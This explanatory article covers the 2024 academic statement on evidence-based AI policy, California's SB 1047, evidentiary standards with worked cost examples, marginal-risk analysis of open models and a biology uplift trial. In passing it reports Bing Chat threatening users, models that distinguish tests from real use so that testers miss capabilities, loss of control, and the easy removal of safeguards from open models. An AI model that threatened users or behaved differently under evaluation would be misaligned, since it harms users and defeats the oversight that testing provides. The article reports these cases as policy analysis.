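# The call by Stanford, Berkeley and other academics for science- and evidence-based AI policy

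## The 2024 statement and the bill that prompted it

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, is a policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI) that seventeen academics published on 24 September 2024. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, led the group. The authors argue that lawmakers should base AI policy on scientific knowledge of the risks, and that strongly binding policy needs strong evidence. Their first paragraph mentions SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom was then deciding whether to sign the bill, and he vetoed it five days after the statement was published.

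The 2024 statement is a few pages long, contains no new research and cites no studies. Bommasani and colleagues first published it on a website called Understanding AI Safety. It carries weight because of who signed it and when it came out.

### Evidence-based policy

The term "evidence-based policy" is older than the dispute over AI. It means policy that officials choose by using research findings systematically, and the usual account traces the idea to medicine. Oliver, Lorenc and Innvær (2014), in *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, date evidence-based medicine to at least 1972, when Archie Cochrane published his work on effectiveness and efficiency in health care. Cochrane and his followers wanted doctors to abandon treatments that were harmful or useless and adopt those that research had shown to work. They relied on systematic reviews, which gather the sound studies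 of a question, and ideally on randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance. Others soon asked whether decisions about whole populations could be based on the same kind of evidence. Oliver and colleagues warn that this account is a little too neat, since governments had other reasons for bringing researchers and officials together, but it does explain the origin of the vocabulary.

A policymaker who takes evidence-based policy seriously looks up what studies have found before choosing a measure, gives better studies more weight, compares the measure with an alternative, and drops it if it fails. This is harder in government than in a hospital. Medicine has an agreed ranking of methods, with randomised trials and reviews of them at the top. Cairney and Oliver (2017), in *Evidence-based policymaking is not like evidence-based medicine*, point out that officials do not share this ranking,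 use many kinds of evidence, and have to turn competing values into decisions. Even in medicine, studies do not settle everything. The British Medical Journal editorial *Evidence based medicine* (1996) described the practice as combining the doctor's own expertise with the best outside evidence.

AI adds a difficulty to evidence-based policy because much of the argument is over whether the risks exist and how bad they could get. A medical trial, by contrast, tests a remedy for an illness that everybody agrees exists.

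### California's SB 1047

The 2024 debate was mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. It consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Models have tended to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power, or "compute", so lawmakers often use the amount of training compute to identify frontier models.

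Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass deaths or comparable damage. People who worry about it usually mean biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the authority of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them.

Both ideas took legal form in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the work of the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. A developer who took a covered model and trained it further, at a cost of more than $10 million and with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, also fell under it. From 2027 a state agency was to revise the compute thresholds every year, subject to the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The harms that the bill addressed, "critical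 harms", were of four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm of the same size from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

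Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count.

The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harms. They would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the state's Attorney General. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not have released a model that still posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.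 The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

Most of these duties are process regulation, meaning rules on how developers work, such as duties to test, document and report. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is substantive regulation, since it limits what developers may do with their systems. The Attorney General could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered developers to change their practices. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have weighed the quality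 of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of rival companies.

The State Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, 30 to 9. According to *Bill Texts* from LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, the bill reached Newsom on 9 September. The 2024 statement therefore appeared after both chambers had passed the bill, when only Newsom's decision remained. He vetoed it on 29 September. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) that he objected to the bill because it singled out large and expensive models.

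### The authors

The seventeen authors came from ten institutions, eight of them American. Six were at Stanford: Bommasani, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Dan Jurafsky and Sanmi Koyejo, and the legal scholar Daniel Ho. Song and Ion Stoica were at Berkeley, and Sanjeev Arora and Arvind Narayanan were at Princeton. The other seven authors each came from a different institution. They included the sociologist Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau of McGill University in Montreal. All seventeen, with three new co-authors, wrote about the subject again in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in the journal Science on 31 July 2025 (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025).

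Li also links the group to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, or HAI. Conley (2019), in *Stanford launches new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reported that it opened in March 2019 under Li and John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. HAI funds research across many disciplines and works on policy with government, companies and civil society. Stanford HAI said that in its first five years it provided more than $40 million in research funding and supported over 300 Stanford scholars. By 2026 James Landay was its director, and Li held the title of founding director. The 2024 statement, however, was written by individual academics. It does not mention HAI, and the Stanford authors list only the university as their affiliation.

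### What the authors wrote

They begin from the premise that people who study AI and people who work on AI policy do not agree on what evidence good policy should rest on, citing the dispute over SB 1047 as an example. They see disagreement about which risks deserve priority, whether and when those risks will occur, and who should be responsible for them. They do not tell Newsom what to do with the bill, although two of them, Li and Stoica, had publicly opposed it.

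From this premise, Bommasani and colleagues derive their central rule that AI policy should draw on scientific understanding of the risks and of how to reduce them. For "highly committal policy", they therefore hold that "the evidence of the associated AI risks should meet a high evidentiary standard". An evidentiary standard is how strong the evidence of a risk must be before it justifies a given policy. They never define "highly committal", but it most naturally means costly and hard to reverse. They warn that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Because they think current understanding is "quite limited", they spend the rest of the text on five priorities for improving it.

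The statement first calls for investment in research on AI's risks to grow as models become more capable, and for governments to support this research in universities, civil society, public bodies and industry. The subjects include discrimination, scams, misinformation, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, cybersecurity, environmental risks, biosecurity and "extreme risks", which the statement does not explain. Some researchers who worked on discrimination regarded talk of catastrophe as a distraction from harms already under way. The statement lists both sets of concerns in one sentence and does not rank them. It proposes assessing each by its marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing technology, such as a search engine, already allows. SB 1047 had a rough version of the same test in its exception for information that people could get elsewhere. The research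 findings would help decide whether and how to release a model, and which uses to permit.

The statement is tentative about transparency, its second priority. It argues that disclosure requirements for advanced models would help people analyse the risks, and it suggests a registry of capable models, but it leaves most of the details for further study. One open question is which companies and models the rules should cover. The federal executive order on AI then in force and the European Union's AI Act both set thresholds by training compute, and the statement objects that "there is currently no solid evidence behind these numbers". The same objection applies to SB 1047, though the bill provided for yearly revision. Another open question is what developers should tell the public, trusted third parties and the government. This could include a model's size, its training data and methods, its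 test results, and incidents such as theft or accidental release of the weights. SB 1047 would have required developers to report such incidents if they raised the risk of a critical harm.

The summary describes the third priority as monitoring harms after release, but the fuller passage proposes an early warning system that starts in the laboratory. Researchers would test models for dangerous capabilities, partly by red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Once a model was in use, the system would collect reports of actual misuse and its consequences in individual fields, such as biotechnology and cybersecurity. The authors do not yet know who should receive the warnings. They write that current models may not be capable of devastating harm, but that much more powerful and risky ones are likely "in the near future", and they want the system "as soon as possible"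 so that society has time to respond. This suggests that they did not think the danger was remote.

The fourth priority, mitigation and defence, has two parts. The first is research into new ways of building safe AI, because the authors do not want to rely only on today's alignment methods, the techniques developers use to try to make a model behave as they intend. The second is building society's defences against misuse, which the authors compare to an immune system. Their example is better security for the computers that attackers using AI might target.

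Fifth, the authors want to build trust and reduce fragmentation among people who work on AI. They describe two extremes, strong regulation to mitigate extreme risks and no regulation for fear of inhibiting innovation, and present evidence-based policy as "a third approach". Whether this is a middle position depends on which views count as extreme. Wiener called SB 1047 a light-touch bill and is unlikely to have considered his own position extreme. The authors propose joint research projects, forums for respectful debate, and working groups of computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers, officials and people from industry.

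The text closes with a call for a "blueprint", a document that would match conditions that may arise, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. The authors hope that people who cannot agree on how likely a large AI-assisted cyberattack is might still agree on what to do if certain signs appeared. A series of meetings among people of different views and disciplines would work towards it through four milestones:

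1. a classification of the ways in which AI could cause harm;
2. research on the marginal risk of AI for each of them;
3. a classification of the policy measures available;
4. the blueprint itself.

Only the second of the four calls for new measurements of risk, and the central rule depends on it most. The statement sets no date for any of the four and names no organisation to run the meetings.

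## Strong regulation needs strong evidence: the central rule

The central rule of the 2024 statement is that "highly committal policy" needs evidence of "a high evidentiary standard". Bommasani and colleagues state the rule in a single sentence and define neither term. Their next sentence refers to "significant legislation", so by "highly committal" they may have meant little more than "significant". A "high" standard could require showing that the risk is more likely than not, that it is nearly certain, or that several independent teams have found it. The rule also covers only evidence of the risks, and the authors set no standard of proof for a policy's costs or effectiveness.

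A lawmaker has to decide what counts as "strong regulation" and "strong evidence" before applying the rule. SB 1047 is a natural test case because the academics who proposed the rule had the bill in mind, and because its supporters and opponents disagreed sharply about how burdensome it was.

### What would make a policy "highly committal"

On one reading, a committal policy is a costly one, and supporters of SB 1047 thought the bill's costs were small. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called it a "light touch" and a bare minimum. In *Yoshua Bengio: California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Senator Wiener's office helped to place, he argued that developers would assess their own risks and that the duties closely matched promises many of them had already made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus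 made the same point about voluntary promises, and wrote in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill asked for "reasonable safeguards" against severe risks and did not require developers to remove those risks entirely. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, added that ordinary negligence law already obliges AI developers to take reasonable care, so the bill largely spelled out an existing duty.

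Fei-Fei Li, by contrast, saw a heavy bill. Li (2024), in the Fortune essay *‘The Godmother of AI’*, objected to three provisions in particular:

- the liability of the original developer when somebody else misuses a model, since no developer can predict every use;
- the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", which she expected to frighten programmers away from building on open models, the ones whose weights anybody can download;
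- the compute and cost threshold, which she called arbitrary, and which she thought would catch universities too if public investment in their AI research grew.

The final text addresses some of this criticism. It required reasonable care, which is much less than predicting every use, and it limited the shutdown duty to models that the developer still controls. An amendment in June 2024 had left that limit unclear, according to Brookings, but the last round of amendments clarified it. The remaining burden fell mostly on developers who release their models openly. People can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might have found that a developer who released a dangerous model openly had not taken reasonable care. Bengio conceded that for much more advanced open models, compliance would be no "trivial box-checking exercise". In *Is a "Rogue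 AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, an interview from Stanford Law School, the law professor Mark Lemley said that large companies could set up compliance systems much more easily than startups, and that the burden on open-source developers would still be significant after the amendments. His point about startups applies only to those that can afford to exceed the bill's cost thresholds.

The answer is different if the test is irreversibility, because releasing a powerful open model is harder to undo than SB 1047 would have been. California could have repealed the bill, a state agency would have revised its thresholds every year, and a developer who held back a model could have released it later. But nobody can take back a model's weights once the public has downloaded them. Bengio's example was an open model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, against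 the developer's terms of use.

Repealing a law does not undo all its effects. A company that has left the state may not return, and an agency acquires staff and allies. Li, Bommasani, Song and other signatories of the 2024 statement later made a related point in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested. The report uses the history of the internet to argue that early choices in technology and governance can create "enduring path dependencies". It treats this as a reason to build safety in early, but it is equally a reason to write the first law carefully.

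Breadth is the third candidate, and SB 1047 covered a narrow group. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener argued that the $10 million threshold for adapting an existing model reflected the concerns of open-source developers. One part of the bill reached beyond AI developers to companies that rent out very large computing clusters. These companies would have had to identify any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model, ask whether the customer meant to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's computers. The bill would have capped the fine for a first violation of these duties at $50,000.

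The two sides would therefore class different provisions as highly committal. Li would include the developer's liability, the shutdown duty and presumably the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Bengio and Marcus would include none of the testing and reporting duties, and at most the release ban where it affected open models. The ban was later weakened somewhat. Brookings reported that an amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic let the Attorney General sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. The final text applies roughly that limit to the main penalties, but not to court orders.

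Li's essay does not criticise SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports or whistleblower protections, and the 2024 statement favours much the same kind of disclosure. The most sensible reading of "highly committal" is both costly and hard to reverse. On that reading, most of the bill never had to meet the high standard, and the parts worth arguing about are the release ban and the liability behind it.

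### How strong the evidence has to be

A simple calculation shows what is right in the rule. Let L be the size of a possible loss and p the chance that it happens in a given period. A policy costs C over that period and removes a share e of the chance, so that e = 0.5 means it halves the chance. The policy then prevents an expected loss of e × p × L. It is worth its cost when e × p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

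p > C / (eL).

The right-hand side is the evidentiary standard expressed as a number. It rises with the cost of the policy, as Bommasani and colleagues want, but it falls as the possible loss grows and rises steeply if the policy hardly works. The same evidence can therefore justify one rule and not another, and even an improbable risk can justify a low-cost rule.

In an invented example, the best guess is that an AI risk has a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is real, there is a 5 percent chance each year of a $1 trillion loss, and a rule would halve that chance. After one year, a study will settle whether the risk is real.

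On current evidence, there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real and, if it is, a 5 percent chance of the loss each year. The yearly chance of the loss is therefore 0.5 percent, and the expected loss is $5 billion a year. The rule prevents half of that, or $2.5 billion. If the rule costs $1 billion a year, its expected net gain in the first year is $1.5 billion. The legislature should pass it now, even though there is a 90 percent chance that the risk isn't real, as long as it can repeal the rule at any time and does so if the study finds no risk.

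Now suppose that the rule costs $30 billion up front, none of it recoverable. Over ten years it prevents an expected loss of $25 billion, so adopting it today loses $5 billion on average. Waiting for the study is much better because the legislature then spends the money only if the risk proves real, which has a 10 percent chance, and the rule still applies for the remaining nine years.

| Choice | Risk is real (10%) | Risk is not real (90%) | Average |
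|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the $30 billion rule now | $250bn − $30bn = +$220bn | −$30bn | −$5bn |
| Wait a year, adopt only if the risk is real | $225bn − $30bn = +$195bn | 0 | +$19.5bn |
| Never adopt it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The example also shows how much the standard of evidence should vary. The reversible rule is worth adopting if the chance that the risk is real exceeds 4 percent. For the irreversible rule, the threshold is 12 percent if no study is coming. If a study is a year away, adopting the irreversible rule now is better than waiting only if the chance is above about 55 percent. The example therefore supports the central rule most strongly when a policy is costly and irreversible and good evidence is on its way. In that case, lawmakers should require that the risk be more likely than not.

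The example simplifies a great deal. It values money in later years the same as money now, treats a trillion-dollar loss as exactly a thousand times as bad as a billion-dollar one, and allows the loss to happen more than once. It also assumes that everybody knows how well the rule works and that it will work as well next year as this year. If developers released their weights in the meantime, and the rule could remove only a quarter of the risk as a result, the gain from waiting would fall from $19.5 billion to $8.25 billion. Finally, the example takes the 10 percent as given, though some people in this debate deny that anybody can put a number on such a risk.

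### When nobody carries out the study

The most doubtful assumption is that the study will arrive on its own. If no study is coming, waiting gains nothing, and the chance of a real risk needed to justify the irreversible rule drops from 55 percent back to 12 percent. A lawmaker who puts the chance that the risk is real at 20 percent should wait if the study is coming, because waiting gains $39 billion on average, compared with $20 billion from adopting the rule today. Without a study, the same lawmaker should adopt the rule today. At 10 percent, the lawmaker should still reject the $30 billion rule, but would then be leaving the risk alone based on a guess rather than waiting for evidence.

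There are good reasons to doubt that companies will volunteer the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an explanation of the cause. Nobody was harmed, so the episode proves little about serious dangers, but the incentive to keep quiet is more general. The paper quotes standard legal advice that companies should be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later read the memo to a jury. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence to share, even if it wants to.

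A study can also be wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review commissioned by governments, that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. If the study in the example missed a real risk half the time, the gain from waiting would halve to about $9.75 billion.

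Casper and colleagues conclude that too high a standard of evidence is self-defeating when lawmakers apply it to rules that would produce the evidence. The example supports them. If there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real, a law that made the study happen would raise the expected gain from zero to $19.5 billion, so it would be worth passing at any lower cost, even without strong evidence of the risk. Bommasani and colleagues also want to produce evidence, and they call for public research money and favour transparency requirements. They never make clear whether a transparency law must itself meet the high standard, but one that is cheap and easy to repeal should not have to.

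### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Officials rarely know how long good evidence will take to arrive. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

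The wording has changed since the first edition in January 2025, which the California study quotes. In that edition, the danger of acting early was that measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and the danger of waiting was that society might be unprepared, or that mitigation might become impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. The 2026 summary refers instead to entrenchment, which is closer to the worry about committal policy. Between them, the two versions identify two outcomes that people cannot undo, a bad law and a missed chance to prevent harm. The $30 billion rule covers only the bad law, and a fair use of the central rule would have to count both.

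The dilemma favours neither side, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included both Bommasani and Casper. Three other signatories of the 2024 statement, Narayanan, Nelson and Gaël Varoquaux, were senior advisers. People who disagree about policy can evidently agree on this description of the problem.

### Precaution and its victims

Some advocates of early action would drop the cost comparison when the possible loss is bad enough. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a grave threat is no reason to delay protection against it. The argument is most persuasive for ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. An insurer can rely on averages because good years pay for bad ones, but averages are less useful to a society that one bad year could destroy. A 1 percent yearly chance of ruin adds up to a 63 percent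 chance over a century, and earlier savings are of no use after ruin. Defenders of precaution therefore want protection before there is proof, because proof might come only with the disaster.

Opponents reply that precaution can also do harm. If a rule delays a useful medicine by a year, some patients die for lack of it, though nobody will ever know who they were. The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a version of this argument in July 2026, in a post quoted in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). He was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and wrote that those who steered nuclear power "destroyed it". Casper and colleagues report that Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the precautionary principle in their book *AI Snake Oil*, and want policymakers to stay noncommittal under uncertainty and not act on speculative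 estimates of risk.

If nothing restrains the principle, any imaginable catastrophe justifies any rule, because C / (eL) shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit. The principle also can't settle a choice when both options carry a chance of ruin, for instance if slowing AI down also slowed the defence against a pandemic. Its defenders therefore have to say which dangers are credible enough to count, which is still an evidentiary standard, though a lower one. It seems right that the standard should be lower for ruin than for other losses, but it cannot be zero.

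Much of SB 1047 covered harms short of ruin. Damage from cyberattacks or poorly supervised models counted as a critical harm once it reached $500 million, a loss California would survive. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits sets a high bar for regulating a loss of that size. A rule that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would be worth it only if the yearly chance of the loss were above 4 percent. The case for the bill therefore rested on the much larger losses that its definition also covered.

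### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a group of economists drew nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a four-sentence statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed it at first, and two days later Axios reported nearly 2,000 signatories. The signatories hold that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and may change the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this now and to start building "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

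Their subject is jobs and living standards, not weapons or loss of control. They differ from the 2024 authors in how much time they think there is to act. Bommasani and colleagues make strong evidence a condition of strong policy. Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, said in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". He reasoned that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years. In the example, he doubts that the study will be finished before the loss occurs.

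The signatories do not claim to know what is coming. "We are driving in the fog", Cunningham said in the same announcement. Lichtenberg (2026) credits the remark to Korinek in his Fortune article *‘We are driving in the fog’*, and interprets the statement as a demand for the means to see clearly, made by people who admit that they cannot. He also shows that a study that settles the question may be far off. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had compared five measures of how exposed jobs are to AI. They disagreed most about the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. The measures based on what AI could do in theory were higher than those based on how workers actually use it.

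Cochrane's remark about nuclear power was a criticism of this statement, which he said would have policymakers act "before they have any idea what they're doing". Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate who signed, answered that the industry is already steering AI's development. In his view, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, amounts to a plan to displace people from meaningful work. If he is right, doing nothing is also a policy and should require evidence too.

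The economists avoided the hardest part of the question by naming no policy. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is Still Ours*, complains that they ask for guardrails without saying who pays for them and for institutions without saying who controls them. Without a policy, the formula has no value for C, so nobody can tell how much evidence the call would need. Better employment statistics would cost little and bind nobody, so supporting them would be consistent with the 2024 statement's rule. A heavy tax on automation would be highly committal on any reading, and a person could sign "We Must Act Now" and still vote against it.

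## Marginal risk: measuring what AI adds

Even with a specific policy in mind, a lawmaker needs to estimate p, the chance of a loss, and part of that chance has nothing to do with AI. Fraudsters sent deceptive emails and terrorists tried to obtain biological weapons before chatbots existed, and a rule on AI would not have stopped them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ask researchers to measure marginal risk, the part that AI adds, and they recommend this again in their 2025 paper in Science.

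The idea grew out of a narrower argument about open models. A December 2023 policy brief by Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and others urged people to judge the danger of open models only after comparing them with older technology or with closed models, which stay on the developer's computers and are used through a website or an app. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, the method follows that recommendation.

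Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a method. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt. The paper defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase risk "by intentional misuse beyond closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies". Seven of its 25 authors later signed the 2024 statement. The statement drops the comparison with closed models, since it is about AI in general, and the restriction to intentional misuse.

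### The six steps

The method adapts threat modelling, in which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and answers six questions:

1. What is the threat? The analyst names the misuse, the people who might attempt it and their resources, because a lone hacker and a government work differently.
2. How much of this harm occurs without open models?
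3. What defences exist already? These include technical ones, such as spam filters, and laws.
4. What evidence shows that open models add risk? A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds none, while one that produces so much abuse material that the police cannot cope does.
5. How easily could society defend itself against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI?
6. What is uncertain, and what has the analyst assumed, for instance about how fast models will improve?

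Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves, with opposite results.

| Question | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and governments | People who target acquaintances or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot produced over 100,000 images |
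| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Several real cases; non-experts can now target a specific person |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same AI | Nobody can recall the models, but platforms can remove images and specially adapted models |
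| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

The second result shows that the method does not always favour the AI industry. It identified a serious added risk where victims already existed, and it indicated where to intervene. The first result applies to the models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the much more capable models that developers have released since.

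They also used the six questions to grade seven published studies, each about a different misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The exception was David Thiel and colleagues' study of child sexual abuse material, which showed added risks that existing measures did not address. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but does not show an increase in risk on its own. Readers can easily mistake "nobody has shown that open models add risk" for "open models add little risk", which would justify a very different policy.

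The paper also acknowledges other limits. The method cannot weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it cannot settle whether to release one. It covers only the kinds of harm people have already thought of. It also cannot make developers and social media platforms cooperate, even if it shows that they need to.

### From a research method to policy advice

In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for advice on open models. Stanford HAI (2024) published a reply dated 27 March from 21 signatories writing in a personal capacity, six of whom later signed the 2024 statement. The signatories wanted federal agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They also supported disclosure requirements, but wrote that "substantive requirements for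 foundation model developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence", and that there was little such evidence except for abuse material and non-consensual images. This position is close to the central rule of the 2024 statement, which appeared six months later. The letter does not mention SB 1047.

The signatories suggested that it may be best to intervene "downstream" of the model. A platform can remove an image, and a company can fix its software, whichever model an attacker used. Such measures also reduce the risk that existed before AI, whereas rules on developers would not. However, they protect people only if somebody pays for them. The signatories also did not explain how long a defence would take to build or what should happen to a dangerous model in the meantime.

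The agency largely agreed. On 30 July 2024 NTIA (2024) announced a report calling for the government to monitor open models without mandating restrictions on them. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if open models pose more of it than three alternatives do: closed models, other technology (including smaller AI models), and the open models already in circulation. Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce had asked for this kind of analysis, as had the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and biological threats.

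Marginal risk proved much harder to measure than to agree on. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. Once an open model's weights have been released, they can't be recalled.

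Bommasani, Alexander Wan and others at Stanford returned to the subject on 9 September 2024, fifteen days before the 2024 statement, when they commented on draft guidance about misuse from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing AI models. Stanford HAI (2024) published their response, most of which concerns better evidence. They wanted developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, to let outsiders run their own tests, and to monitor how people use a model after its release. At the time, only three of fourteen major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. They also warned that test results are a lower bound on what a model can do. In one study, changing the format of the questions altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

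The same response asks the institute to affirm that its guidance should not discourage developers from releasing open models "absent evidence of marginal risk". But if tests tend to understate what a model can do, as the response itself warns, a lack of evidence is a weak reason to release a model that nobody can recall. Evidence is also scarce, so the default of not discouraging release decides most cases. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, has used the same scarcity to argue against any new rules.

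A default in favour of release makes good sense for a model clearly weaker than those already available, but much less for the most capable model in the world, because there is nothing comparable to measure it against. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes matching safeguards to how an open model compares with the best closed ones. Open models that exceed the best closed ones would undergo the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Models equal to the best closed ones would go through standard tests, and models well below them would need only lighter measures.

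### Biological weapons

The comparison matters for biological weapons, for example, because libraries as well as language models can provide accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues criticised a 2023 study by Anjali Gopal and others of whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic agents. The study clearly described the threat of somebody without training obtaining and making a dangerous virus. But it did not examine how far such a person could get without a model, or compare the model's answers with what was on the internet. It also left out existing defences such as controls on the purchase of raw materials.

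The think tank RAND and the AI company OpenAI each published an early uplift study in 2024. Uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous or related task with and without AI help. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither study found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. Both studies dealt with finding information and planning on paper. They left open whether AI could help a beginner in a laboratory, where growing cells and handling samples also takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a text.

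In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

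The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study, but the funders had no authority over its design.

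The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 percent succeeding against 55.3 percent, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored.

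Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range if the model is right. The range includes effects from reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. The probability that AI helps at all is about 85 percent.

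The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect for beginners using mid-2025 models, but poor evidence that there was no effect. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Reading "no significant difference" as "no added risk" is the mistake Kapoor and colleagues warned against.

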